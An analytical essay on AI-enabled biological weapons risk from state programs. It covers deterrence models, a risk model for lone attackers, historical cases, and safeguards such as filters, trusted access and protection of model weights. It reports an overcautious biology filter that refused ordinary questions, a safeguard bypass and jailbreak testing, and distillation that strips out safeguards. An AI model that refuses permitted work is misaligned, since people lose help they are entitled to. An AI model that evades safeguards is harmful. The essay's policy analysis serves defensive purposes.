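People who doubt that states want biological weapons usually point to the weapons' imprecision, the taboo against them, and fear of retaliation. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) connects the first two, saying that people regard the weapons as inherently reprehensible because the weapons are unpredictable and indiscriminate. If so, a more precise weapon might weaken the taboo as well as the military objection to imprecision, because a government could claim it had harmed only soldiers.

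Cross and Carus think the taboo matters less than the weapons' lack of military usefulness. They argue that governments are happy to ban a weapon they don't want, and that the number of programs has not risen even if the taboo has weakened. But the taboo must have some force, because almost every government with a program has hidden it. Only the United States and Egypt publicly admitted to having biological weapons while their programs were active.

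The similar taboo against chemical weapons has not stopped governments that found them useful. In 2025, Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia was increasingly using chemical weapons in Ukraine, including chloropicrin, a choking agent. The Kremlin called such accusations "baseless", according to a news digest from MP-IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute. The United States has also determined that Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024. These cases support Cross and Carus's view that usefulness matters more than the taboo. They also suggest that the taboo against biological weapons would offer little protection if AI made those weapons useful.

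### When does deterrence fail?

In a simple model of deterrence, a government would gain *G* from an attack and lose *L* if the victim identified and punished it, with *q* the probability of that happening. If the government considers only these factors, it holds back when *qL* is greater than *G*.

For illustration, suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 100. After an open missile attack, *q* might be 90%, so the expected loss is 90 and the government holds back. If it could disguise the attack well enough to reduce *q* to 5%, the expected loss would be 5 and the attack would look worthwhile. AI could raise *G* by making the weapon more effective, or lower *q* by making the attacker harder to identify.

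The U.S. Intelligence Community believes that states are developing weapons meant to be hard to detect, treat or trace, which could make an attack easier to deny. Uncertainty can last for years, as it did after the Sverdlovsk leak, when outside scientists took 13 years to establish what had happened. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification weakens both detection and deterrence.

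AI may give only limited help to an attacker that wants to avoid being identified or punished. A naturally occurring disease can pass for an ordinary outbreak, but an engineered one could show signs that it came from a laboratory, perhaps one of the few able to make it. Victims also don't always wait for proof, so an attacker could not count on escaping punishment even if nobody could prove its guilt. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the Bush administration invaded Iraq, which had not sent them.

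Leaders of a regime about to fall already expect to lose power and perhaps their lives, so an enemy has little left to threaten. In the model, *L* falls close to zero, and even certain identification would not deter them. This fits Saddam Hussein's statement that he held his weapons back in 1991 while Iraq's sovereignty was not at stake.

But collapsing governments have not always used such weapons. Nazi Germany had thousands of tonnes of nerve agent in 1945 and never used it in battle. Syria's government fell in December 2024 without a confirmed chemical attack in its final days, although inspectors had long doubted that it had given up its whole stock. A leader needs officers to carry out a last order, and they may refuse if they hope to survive the regime and avoid a trial. If AI and automation reduced the number of people needed to launch an attack, this protection would weaken. That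 is an inference, but it seems a more serious reason to worry about replacing people than the loss of a few junior staff who might have defected.

A collapsing government may also lose control of its materials. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* warns that Iran's dual-use chemical and biological materials could be diverted or accidentally released during the fighting. A government program could then supply a terrorist group without anyone deciding to help it.

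**Assassination.** Deterrence works badly against small attacks, because no country is likely to start a war over one death. In February 2026, five European governments said they were confident that a toxin had killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) identifies the toxin as epibatidine, which comes from South American frogs, and concludes that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity. The five governments accused Russia of breaching both the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Russia called the finding "a Western propaganda hoax", according to Reuters' *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026).

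If the five governments are right, a state has killed someone with a biological toxin in the past three years. Four months before the governments' announcement, Cross and Carus had written that nobody was known to have used a biological weapon since the anthrax letters. The case still fits their wider argument, because they treat assassination as the main exception to governments' lack of interest in such weapons.

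Russia faced sanctions and expulsions of its diplomats after it used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but it still poisoned Navalny with Novichok two years later. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, wants members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to suspend Russia's voting rights if it refuses inspections. That would increase the penalty a little, but probably not enough to deter a government that wants an opponent dead. AI would not change much either, because intelligence services have been poisoning people successfully for decades without it.

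**Attacks on crops and livestock.** Cross and Carus think that a government could use disease to damage an enemy's economy covertly. Such an attack would have some of the advantages of an assassination, because it might kill nobody and would be easy to mistake for a natural outbreak, but it could do far more damage. The U.S. Intelligence Community warns that technologies that state programs are now developing could support weapons against agriculture. There is too little public evidence to say whether fear of punishment has prevented such attacks or whether governments have preferred other kinds of sabotage.

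Deterrence can't prevent accidents like the Sverdlovsk leak, because nobody decides to cause them. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects advances in biotechnology to increase the potential for accidental releases, and AI could add to the danger if it led programs to make and test more agents, or more dangerous ones. It might also reduce the danger by replacing some experiments with computer predictions. Even a government that never intended to use its weapons could accidentally start an epidemic, and its own people would probably be the first to fall ill.

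## What happens to a risk estimate when states are added?

Adding states could multiply an estimate of AI's biological risk or barely change it. The result depends mostly on the chance that a government program releases something contagious, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

Righetti built a lone-attacker model for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He published all his inputs, so readers can see which ones would change if the attacker were a government.

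### How the lone-attacker model works

Righetti multiplies six numbers to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics that lone attackers start. He works separately with people who have doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. The six inputs are:

1. How many people of each type could afford the equipment. He starts from American degree statistics, removes people without enough money, and scales the result up to the whole world.
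2. What share of them could make a known virus in a working laboratory. He uses influenza as the benchmark and relies partly on a survey in which experts' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.
3. What share of those would also get past practical obstacles, such as the police. He had no direct data, so he looked at terrorist plots and even at 23 elaborate heists, of which only five failed.
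4. What share would try in a given year, meaning that they put in at least a month of effort. His comparisons include mass shootings, pilot suicides and attempts to assassinate American presidents.
5. How often an attack would become an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. This depends on whether a known strain could spread, whether the attacker picks it, and whether it takes off once released.
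6. How many people such an epidemic would kill, which he bases on natural epidemics.

The table gives his central values. Arrows show what he thinks would change if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack.

| Input | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
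| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The row on practical obstacles is easy to misread in the original because Righetti's summary labels similar percentages as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, while his detailed calculation uses them as success rates.

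With these inputs, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try.

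These results assume that AI gives that much help. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no such jump in novices' success with mid-2025 models.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). Among the six experts alone, expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, so their rough agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been.

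### Why the inputs do not multiply to the result

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice Righetti's 2,000. With AI, the percentage rises to 1.05%, which gives 26,250 deaths a year, again almost twice his 14,000.

The likely reason is that Righetti mixes two kinds of average. He gave each input a range and ran the model 100,000 times with different values from those ranges. His 2,000 seems to be the median, or middle, result of those runs, whereas 2.5 million is a mean. A few enormous results can pull the mean far above the median. If nine runs give 1,000 deaths and a tenth gives 100,000, the median is 1,000 but the mean is 10,900.

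His range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. He models this input with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve, which puts the median at about 1 million. Multiplying by the median gives 1,500 deaths a year without AI and 10,500 with it, much closer to his results.

"Expected deaths" normally refers to the mean, which is also the figure a government would want when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Judging by the width of Righetti's ranges, the mean would be about four times his central figures.

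### A parallel model for states

A similar model for governments needs fewer terms, because a state program already has trained staff, a laboratory and permission to work:

Expected deaths per year = N × (u × Dᵤ + a × Dₐ)

Here *N* is the number of programs, *u* is the yearly chance that a program uses its weapons, and *a* is the yearly chance of an accidental release. *Dᵤ* and *Dₐ* are the average deaths per use and per accidental release.

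AI could change every term. It probably adds little to *N*, but it could raise *u* by making weapons more useful or attacks easier to deny, and it could raise or lower *a*.

Adding states could affect deaths per event the most. In Righetti's second scenario, AI also helps someone find a virus that could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. Many of the experts he interviewed thought an individual was unlikely to discover such a virus, since professional research groups struggle to. A state program could at least put a team on the problem for years, as the Soviet Union did with its engineered strains. The part of Righetti's model that adds the most deaths therefore fits a government better than a lone attacker.

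These effects also multiply. If AI doubled both the chance that a program used its weapons and the deaths that followed, expected deaths from deliberate use would quadruple.

### How much would AI have to add?

The calculation below is illustrative because nobody knows the real values. It shows how much AI would have to increase the danger from states to match the 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's central result for lone attackers.

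If each event killed 2.5 million people, AI would have to raise the combined yearly chance of an event by 12,000 / 2,500,000, or 0.48 percentage points. That is 0.24 points for each of the two countries the US government accuses of having offensive programs. If each event killed 20,000 people, AI would have to cause an extra 0.6 events a year.

| Type of event | Deaths per event | Extra events needed per year | Roughly one every |
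|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.0048 | 208 years |
| Anthrax attack on a large city, high estimate | 3 million | 0.004 | 250 years |
| Anthrax attack on a large city, low estimate | 130,000 | 0.092 | 11 years |
| Smaller attack with a non-contagious agent | 20,000 | 0.6 | 20 months |
| Leak on the scale of Sverdlovsk | 66 | 182 | 2 days |

The 0.48 figure is somewhat too favorable to the critics' case because it probably divides a difference between medians by a mean. If epidemics kill the same number of people whoever starts them, deaths per event cancel out, and states would have to add as much probability as lone attackers do, about 0.9 percentage points, or 0.45 for each of two programs. But the reviewers' figures imply only 6,000 extra deaths from lone attackers, which would halve the 0.48.

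The choice of weapon matters more than either correction. An extra attack every 20 months would far exceed anything governments have done with biological weapons since 1945, but one extra epidemic every century or two is much harder to dismiss. If most of today's state programs are meant to produce poisons for assassinations, as American intelligence agencies believe, adding them to the model changes the total very little. But if even one is working on a contagious virus, a small increase in the chance that the virus escapes or is used could add as much risk as the whole lone-attacker estimate.

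Anthrax is an exception because it does not spread between people but could still kill on that scale. The range in the table comes from a 1993 US Office of Technology Assessment estimate for an attack on Washington, which Righetti cites when explaining what he left out. He thinks an attack that size is probably beyond lone attackers and possible only for groups with at least moderate resources. His total therefore omits a large risk that a government is better placed to create.

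AI could also reach the break-even point by making an epidemic deadlier, without making one more likely. Suppose two programs together have a 0.2% chance each year of starting an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, or 5,000 expected deaths a year. If AI led them to work with a virus that would kill 10 million, expected deaths would rise to 20,000 a year, and the increase of 15,000 would exceed Righetti's 12,000.

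### Which inputs can history inform?

The number of programs is the easiest input to estimate, although any count could miss a small secret program. The chance of deliberate use is much harder to estimate, because only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale.

Nobody has shown that a state weapons program caused an epidemic that killed millions, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the two dozen or so known programs lasted 20 years each on average, which is a guess, they ran for about 480 program-years in total. Even if the true chance of such an epidemic were 0.24% per program per year, there would be a 32% chance of seeing none in that time (0.9976^480). Many of those programs never worked seriously on contagious agents, so the relevant record is shorter and the evidence weaker still. The record also concerns the risk without AI, whereas the break-even depends on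 how much AI adds.

Historical evidence seems more promising for accidents, since they happen without anyone deciding to attack. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a review of known incidents, describes the risk from laboratory accidents as clear but small and the risk from developing biological weapons as hard to quantify. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk shows that a weapons program can kill people by accident, but anthrax could not start an epidemic. The 1977 influenza is the best candidate for an epidemic that an accident started.

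### The 1977 influenza

An H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China in the spring of 1977, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. H1N1 had stopped circulating in 1957, so people under about 20 had little immunity. The 1977 virus was almost genetically identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza normally changes quickly as it spreads, so the virus had probably been frozen for most of the intervening years.

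Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, considered whether the 1977 virus came from a laboratory accident, an escape from a live-vaccine trial, or deliberate release as a weapon. They concluded that the virus was probably not natural but that the available evidence could not settle its origin.

Other researchers have been more confident, though they disagree about the virus's origin. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that the source was thought to be vaccine trials in the Far East that exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2024). He based this on conversations with Chi-Ming Chu, China's leading influenza expert. Michael Osterholm, an American epidemiologist, was convinced that the virus leaked from a Russian laboratory developing a live vaccine, according to *Engaging the normative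 question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) treats an accidental release during laboratory work as established. It notes that many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, a typical sign of live-vaccine research.

*A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) connects the virus to an outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base in early 1976. The outbreak led the United States to start a national vaccination program, and the scare set off a worldwide surge of research on H1N1 viruses. If the paper is right, preparations for a swine influenza epidemic that never came caused the later epidemic.

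The state model's estimate depends heavily on the virus's origin. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but a commonly quoted figure is 700,000. If the virus escaped from a weapons program, that would count as one accidental epidemic in the 480 assumed program-years. At that rate, two programs today would account for about 2,900 expected deaths a year before any help from AI, which is more than Righetti's central figure for lone attackers. If the virus came from a vaccine trial, the weapons programs' record contains no accidental epidemic, and the case belongs in an estimate for medical research.

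The vaccine explanation fits the evidence better. A government may well have been responsible, since armies and state institutes run vaccine trials, but a vaccine trial isn't a weapons program. The case is still useful for one input to the risk estimate, because it suggests that a stored virus can spread around the world once enough people have lost immunity to it.

### Forecasts that include states

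Forecasters have the same shortage of cases. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. The questions covered state and non-state use of biological weapons separately. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that most forecasters started from a base rate of zero for nearly all the questions about weapons use. The exception was the question about a state attack that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan had carried one out.

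Many participants doubted that governments would want these weapons. One saw little reason for a government to use them for mass killing when guns, poisons and nuclear weapons are easier to aim. Both groups nevertheless expected several countries to be suspected of having programs by 2050. They also expected fewer than one laboratory escape killing at least 1,000 people by then.

The specialists' answers were not very consistent with one another. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen was 3%, against 0.8% for the superforecasters, yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for weapons use and laboratory escapes. Williams suggests that some people may not have related their overall estimate to its parts, or that the specialists had other routes to catastrophe in mind. There were also few specialists, and the institute had recruited partly among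 people who study existential risk.

A newer survey covers AI but does not separate state from non-state actors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median yearly chance of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

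The survey's 0.3% covers every human cause, including states and accidents, whereas Righetti's 0.15% covers only lone attackers. He thinks laboratory accidents may explain part of the gap. The gap does not measure the risk from states, because different people made the estimates and the survey covered only epidemics at least ten times as deadly as Righetti's minimum.

The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if AI models were also better protected against misuse and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. They were asked about non-experts helped by AI, so their estimates are weak evidence of how well the same measures would work against a government.

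## What would developers and governments do differently if states were the main concern?

Developers would put less effort into filters that stop amateurs and more into checking who their users are, keeping records of what those users do, and preventing the theft of model weights. Governments would spend more on intelligence, tracing attacks and laboratory safety. A company cannot keep AI away from a large state for long, but it could slow down a weaker one, and it might notice weapons work that an intelligence agency had missed.

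Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, gives rough estimates of the novel-weapons threat that can help compare these measures. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic gives each well-resourced actor a 1% to 10% chance of attempting such a weapon, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. It gives a finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used deliberately or released accidentally. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's total range is ten times higher, at 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten actors.

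Mowshowitz thinks these odds are too low, especially for attempts, since Anthropic itself believes that secret programs exist. The estimate also covers all well-resourced teams, not only governments. But the three steps are useful even if the numbers are wrong. An AI company can mainly make success less likely. Governments can influence every step, and can also reduce deaths after a release.

| Measure | What it mainly reduces | Value if states are the main concern |
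|---|---|---|
| Long tests with expert teams | Uncertainty about the risk | Rises |
| Classifiers built to stop novices | Chance of success | Falls |
| Identity checks and trusted access | Chance of success | Rises, but front organisations may pass |
| Records of what users do | Chance of staying hidden | Rises |
| Screening of DNA orders | Chance of success | Falls |
| Protection of model weights | Chance of success | Rises most |
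| Export controls on models | Chance of success | Rises a little |
| BWC inspections | Attempts | Rises, if members can agree on them |
| Intelligence and help for defectors | Attempts | Rises |
| Attribution | Deliberate use | Rises |
| Laboratory safety | Accidental release | Rises |
| Vaccines and early detection | Deaths after a release | Stays high |

### Longer tests, on more kinds of weapon

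Anthropic admitted in February that its tests made it hard to tell how much Claude would help someone with a complex project lasting months. If the likely attacker were a government, long trials of expert teams doing harmless work would become a priority. Recording only whether a team succeeded would miss most of the benefit to a program that could have succeeded without AI.

One practical problem with long tests is that models change before the tests can finish. A six-month trial of Mythos 5 that began in June 2026 would have ended about three months after Mythos 5.1 appeared. A developer could let the teams switch to each new model as it arrived. The result would be less tidy but would still show how well the short tests predict real work.

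Tests would also need to cover toxins and chemicals. A test about pandemic viruses reveals little about whether a model could help with assassination, which American intelligence agencies consider a common purpose of state programs. Pandemics still deserve priority if the aim is to prevent the most deaths, so developers would add these tests and keep the existing ones.

Government testers could also play a larger part. Mowshowitz notes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. A skilled government team also resembles a state attacker more closely than the hackers in Anthropic's bug bounty do.

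### Stricter filters and their cost to science

Classifiers built to stop novices let through most of the toxin and venom research in Anthropic's September case studies. A developer can stop more of this work by blocking more biology requests. Anthropic tried that with Claude Fable 5, a general-release version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives state programs as one reason for this caution.

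The filter caused trouble for many people who had nothing to do with weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions users' complaints that Fable 5 would not answer basic biology questions. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut diverted questions by about 85%. This mostly helped people asking about their health, studying biology or treating patients. Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic accepts that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use it for their work.

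Anthropic uses the blood pressure drug captopril to illustrate the difficulty. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter strict enough to stop a state toxin program would probably have stopped that project too.

The strict filter also helps less than it seems to. Since August, Fable 5 has passed diverted questions to Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application. Unless Opus 5's own classifiers intervene, a state scientist loses only the difference in capability between the two models, and so does every legitimate virologist.

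### Trusted access

Trusted access programs, which check a user's identity and institution first, should hinder science less than a filter that applies to everyone. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits selected institutions after reviewing their biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Organisations applying to a separate OpenAI scheme, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, describe themselves and their planned uses.

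Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, researchers in biology and chemistry could use only Opus-class models while the company and the US government set up a program for Mythos-class models. Anthropic has since enrolled the program's first participants.

These checks should work well against lone attackers, who usually have no laboratory or research institute behind them, but a state program may have both. The Soviet virus institute Vector or Iraq's supposed animal-feed plant might well have passed a check of its address, staff and equipment, and even an intelligence agency might not know about such a front.

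Checks also depend on how well people carry them out. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the biological classifiers because someone had applied a setting meant for internal use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside companies had vetted the contractors, but many of these companies could not have screened out even the amateurs in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them. A foreign intelligence service would presumably have found it easier than most attackers to place someone there. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

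### Records of what users do

Because a front organisation can pass an identity check, developers would also need to watch how approved users behave. In February, Anthropic had given less priority to reviewing conversations afterwards because it had found little there that it could act on. By August it was moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is. Anthropic reasons that a weapons project may consist of many requests that each look harmless. This pattern fits a careful state scientist better than an amateur.

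Some customers pay for services that keep no records. The platform behind the chikungunya case reached Claude through one of these services, and Anthropic says this hid the content of the work. Ending such services would make detection easier, but drug companies have good reasons not to leave unpublished research with a supplier. Keeping records for thirty days is also short compared with a program that lasts for years. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records longer only for accounts that have already raised concerns.

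### Screening DNA orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and ask who is buying. These checks do much less against a government with its own laboratories.

Such a government may already have samples of the pathogen, as the bird flu researchers in Anthropic's case studies probably did, or it may be able to make its own DNA. Screening could still slow down a poorer state that has to buy from abroad, and a suspicious order might give an intelligence agency its first clue. Screening costs little and works well against amateurs, so there is no good reason to drop it, but it would not be a top priority if states were the main concern.

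### Stolen weights

Developers would probably increase spending most on protecting model weights, because a government that stole them could get around classifiers, identity checks and records. Anthropic removes some dangerous material from its training data, but it thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this with further training.

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the world's most capable state hackers, and Level 5 should stop even their top-priority operations.

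In February, Anthropic recommended that developers reach roughly Level 4 for models that cross its novel-weapons threshold. Its own protections still fell short of that in August, when it said that no leading developer could stop capable state attackers, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft among the company's highest priorities, and Mowshowitz describes plans for ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. But those are still plans, and a government could make stealing a model a top priority. Stopping such an attempt would take Level 5.

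Weaker protection can still slow a theft. One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take about 23 days, during which the company's security staff might notice.

Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the easier routes. A government that strict identity checks keep away from the best models has more reason to steal one. A developer that introduced trusted access without improving its security could push governments toward theft without reducing the overall risk.

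### Copied and downloaded models

A government can also get much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation by seven laboratories based in China since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 exchanges and makes the copy much better at risky tasks. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's operation would have collected 10,000 about every five minutes.

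These laboratories were trying to build better commercial models, and Anthropic does not accuse them of wanting weapons. But Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology even if the copied answers contain little biology. Blocking biology questions therefore doesn't solve the problem, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. In tests, Anthropic's newest defences against distillation clearly reduced what a copy gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

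Open-weight models make access easier still, because anyone can download them and train them further. China can also build its own models.

### Can companies do anything about states?

These routes all support the common argument that developers should leave states out of their plans because companies can't stop states anyway. The argument is strong for China, and fairly strong for any government with good computer scientists and enough hardware to run a downloaded model. If a filter hinders thousands of virologists and a major power can easily avoid it, it is a bad way to deal with that power.

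The usual reply is that delay is still worth something. How much it is worth depends on the gap between the best restricted models and the best ones that anyone can download. If the gap is six months, even perfect safeguards would keep each new ability away from a capable state for only about six months. ai.rud.is suggests, without giving test results, that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, is already as capable as Mythos 5, which would mean no delay at all. Any delay could matter only if someone used it, for example if vaccine developers worked with a better model than weapons scientists had.

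Detection is a better reason for companies to make the effort. Anthropic argues that early warning from AI companies gives governments time for diplomacy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Even a state that could run its own model may have scientists who prefer Claude and use it carelessly.

When a company bans a suspicious account, it stops helping the user but can no longer see what the user is doing. An intelligence agency might prefer the company to leave the account open, limit it to a weak model, and keep watching. The company would then be knowingly helping what might be a weapons program, so it would need to agree with the government in advance on who decides whether to leave an account open.

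### The June 2026 export controls

The US government has already tried to keep AI models away from foreigners, though not because of biological weapons. On 12 June 2026, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to block access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it blocked access for everyone.

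The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's tests suggested that the controls had protected very little, because weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models it used, so others could repeat the test.

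The controls kept everyone, including American scientists, from using the models for more than two weeks. A foreign weapons program could have carried on with an older Claude model or a Chinese one. Controls like these would make more sense for a model that was far ahead of every alternative, and only if the developer could tell users apart.

The agreement that followed may do more about state programs than the controls did. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models, tell officials quickly about serious misuse, and share its threat intelligence with them before publishing it. This is close to the information exchange Hersman and Nelson proposed.

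### Who would notice misuse by the developer's own government?

A state-centred policy has to consider that the developer's own government, which a terrorist-centred policy can treat as a partner, could also be an attacker. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for Americans with security clearances, has no classifiers and refuses fewer requests related to national security. Anthropic wrote in February that "we do not currently monitor usage". At the time, the strongest version of Claude Gov was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less capable than the company's best model. OpenAI has offered US federal agencies early access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*).

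There are good reasons for such arrangements. An analyst who studies a foreign weapons program may need answers that a classifier would block, and a company that read classified questions would itself be a security risk. Nothing public suggests that anyone has used Claude Gov for weapons work, but Anthropic would probably not find out if someone did.

That leaves Congress, inspectors general, journalists and officials willing to report their colleagues. Their record is mixed. President Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin weapons in 1970, but CIA employees kept a small stock of shellfish toxin, and the public learned of it only during a Senate investigation in 1975. In 2001, journalists revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a plan to reproduce a strain of anthrax that might defeat the existing vaccine. Officials said the work was defensive, but some arms control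 specialists thought parts of it violated the BWC.

One remedy would be to let an inspector general or a congressional committee examine records of Claude Gov's use, which would be stored on the classified network. The company would see nothing secret, and the agency using the model would not be the only one checking how it was used. A similar rule would be just as useful in China or Russia, but neither country has a legislature or courts independent enough to enforce it.

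### Inspections under the BWC

From 1995 to 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

In 2023, a new working group began discussing verification and other ways to strengthen the treaty. It came close to a limited agreement in December 2024 but did not reach the required consensus, and still had no agreement at the end of 2025. The treaty's members are due to hold their next review conference by the end of 2027. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system.

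AI could help inspectors compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, purchases and satellite photographs. Iraq's case suggests this could be useful. UNSCOM found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth media, used to grow bacteria in laboratories, which was far more than its hospitals needed. That discrepancy helped force Iraq to admit to its biological program in 1995.

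But UNSCOM had rights of access that no major power would accept today, and it still needed four years to get that admission. A small laboratory that makes poisons for assassinations would import very little. Inspections would therefore work best against large programs, which are the most dangerous but probably the rarest.

### Intelligence, defectors and attribution

Intelligence on particular programs would become more valuable, as Mauroni has argued. Helping defectors is probably the cheapest way to gather this intelligence. The defectors Pasechnik and Alibek revealed more about the Soviet program than years of satellite photographs had. A government could offer scientists in secret programs a safe way to make contact, asylum for their families and a secure income. Such offers also attract people like Curveball, the Iraqi defector who made up his story, so agencies would need to corroborate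 defectors' claims before acting on them.

Governments can also help a weapons program's staff find other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to dismantle a huge anthrax plant in Kazakhstan and helped fund civilian research by former weapons scientists. This probably reduced the danger from terrorists too, because scientists with a salary had less reason to sell their skills.

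Better attribution would strengthen deterrence by making it harder for a government to deny an attack. American investigators took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins publicly as the sender of the anthrax letters, even though they had the letters and the anthrax. A foreign government that expected such a delay might reasonably hope the victim would lose interest. Governments could build collections of reference samples and agree in advance which laboratories would test the evidence. These steps would do less to deter a terrorist who wants credit or expects to die.

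### Safer laboratories and better defences

Laboratory safety matters more if states are the main concern, because a state program can keep dangerous agents for decades. Governments could let independent inspectors into their own high-security laboratories and publish reports of accidents. Helping a suspected weapons program improve its safety would be harder to justify. Better equipment might prevent another accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, but it might also encourage staff to try more dangerous work.

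Vaccines, early detection of outbreaks, masks and cleaner indoor air protect people whoever the attacker is. They would also help against natural epidemics, so governments could justify much of the spending even if both sides of the dispute have exaggerated the threat.

AI companies disagree about how much these defences can achieve. Anthropic wrote in February that robust defences against biological weapons are hard to build, and that it was hard to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh the risks AI adds. OpenAI seems more hopeful. Through *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it pays for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind on early detection, screening and preparation for pandemics.

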